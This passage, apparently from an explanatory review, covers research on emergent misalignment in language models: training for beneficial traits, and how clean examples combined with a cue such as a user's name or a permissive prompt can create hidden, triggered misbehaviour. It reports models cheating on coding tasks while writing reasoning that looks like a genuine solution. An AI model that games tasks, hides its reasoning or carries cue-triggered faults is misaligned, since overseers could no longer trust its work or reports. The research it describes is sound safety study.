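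The UK team also noticed that when they penalised a model for drifting from its starting point, it more often cheated while writing reasoning that appeared to solve the problem, and it showed less misconduct elsewhere. The experiment with reinforcement learning alone used no such penalty, so the penalty cannot explain that experiment's result.

### Training on good behaviour

If bad behaviour can spread from one domain, good behaviour might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations that called for them in 12 domains, including law, education and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a warehouse manager wants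 to update the software of 620 working robots to brighten their lights, and a good answer limits the update to a few robots at their chargers.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and the rest was the usual tasks. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of compute on only the usual tasks. The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

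The most informative run used only conversations about health. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning rose from 59.5% to 66.3%. On a test based on Betley and colleagues' work, the improvement was only 3.7 points and could have been due to chance. A model from a separate run that left out health and science still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

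To find out whether the conversations or the rewards mattered, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, while rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven. Adding varied situations was therefore not enough unless the grader also rewarded the intended behaviour in them.

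The researchers then fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice and compared it with a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evaluation | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
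| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but bad behaviour spread to other areas much less in the model that had earlier been trained for beneficial traits. This is some evidence that earlier training can limit emergent misalignment. The beneficial traits may not be the cause, though, because any long run of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

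The results also don't prove that all these behaviours come from a single good character. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.107. That is more than chance would produce, but a model that did well on one evaluation often did badly on another.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, December 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and data. GPT-OSS-20B improved in domains it had not trained on and on separate alignment tests, and it became harder to steer with malicious prompts. The effects were much weaker on two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. The paper suggests that those models had less room to improve, and that the invented conversations may have been too poor to teach them much. If the poor conversations were a cause, extra training of this kind will help strong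 models only when its examples and judgements are better than what the models already produce.

### Clean examples and a hidden fault

Good training can also have an unwelcome effect when it closely resembles the bad training. This happened when Clarke and colleagues mixed clean answers into their cheating examples. Their other experiments show how general the effect is and when it doesn't occur.

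Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4.1 began to sound like the 19th century after training on outdated bird names. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 such examples, all in reply to a user called Michael, and at most 10.0% of its later answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. They then added 20,000 examples in which other users asked the same question and received modern names. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% but stayed low for other users.

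The same thing happened in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then misread 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they had the patch. When training also included 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with correct labels, that rate rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast between patched and ordinary images of 0 to 4 rather than from the amount of extra data.

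The bad examples need a recognisable cue. In the experiment where a model learned to answer Michael in German, it never did so after the researchers removed the names from the data. The data must also contain enough bad examples, about 500 in that case. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were bad, and it was zero when all or none of them were. A developer who tested the bad examples by training on them alone would have concluded that they were harmless.

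Clarke and colleagues describe two ways ordinary training could create such a contrast. The first is training one model on the answers of several specialist models, as the developers of DeepSeek and Kimi have done. If the coding specialist has picked up a bad trait, its answers serve as the bad examples, the other specialists' answers serve as the clean ones, and the subject is the cue that distinguishes them. The new model might then show the trait only when it writes code.

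The second is inoculation prompting. If developers use a permissive prompt only where a model can cheat, that prompt could become the cue. Qwen3-8B also misbehaved in about 10% of answers under a prompt that only resembled the one in its training, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. The researchers used small models and purpose-built data, and nobody has yet shown the effect in the training of a leading model.

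### How the added tasks change the outcome

The calculation about medical advice can be extended to different kinds of variety. Let each subject have its own rule, like *v* for medicine, and let a cue, such as a user's name, have one too. Training still looks for the smallest total change that fits all the examples:

| Training | Misconduct on medical questions | Misconduct on an unfamiliar subject |
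|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 1 | 0.80 |
| Bad advice on medicine and four other subjects | 1 | 0.95 |
| Bad medical advice, good advice on five other subjects | 1 | 0.16 |
| Bad medical advice to one user, good medical advice to others | 1 for that user, 0 for others | 1 for that user, 0 for others |

When a model is trained to give bad medical advice, adding bad advice on more subjects spreads the fault, because a single change of character then produces bad advice on all of them. Adding good advice on other subjects penalizes that change and keeps the fault closer to medicine. Adding good medical advice, with a cue that distinguishes it from the bad, ties the fault to the cue, which can then bring it out on any subject. Training on more tasks can therefore spread a disposition, correct it or teach the model when to show it, depending on what the added tasks reward and how they differ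 from the faulty ones.

The calculation leaves out the fading with distance that Li and colleagues measured, and it assumes that the model fits every example exactly. But it shows why the good advice on other subjects does not remove the need to repair the medical grader. A developer who tested only unfamiliar subjects would see misconduct fall from 0.80 to 0.16, even though the medical advice was as bad as before.
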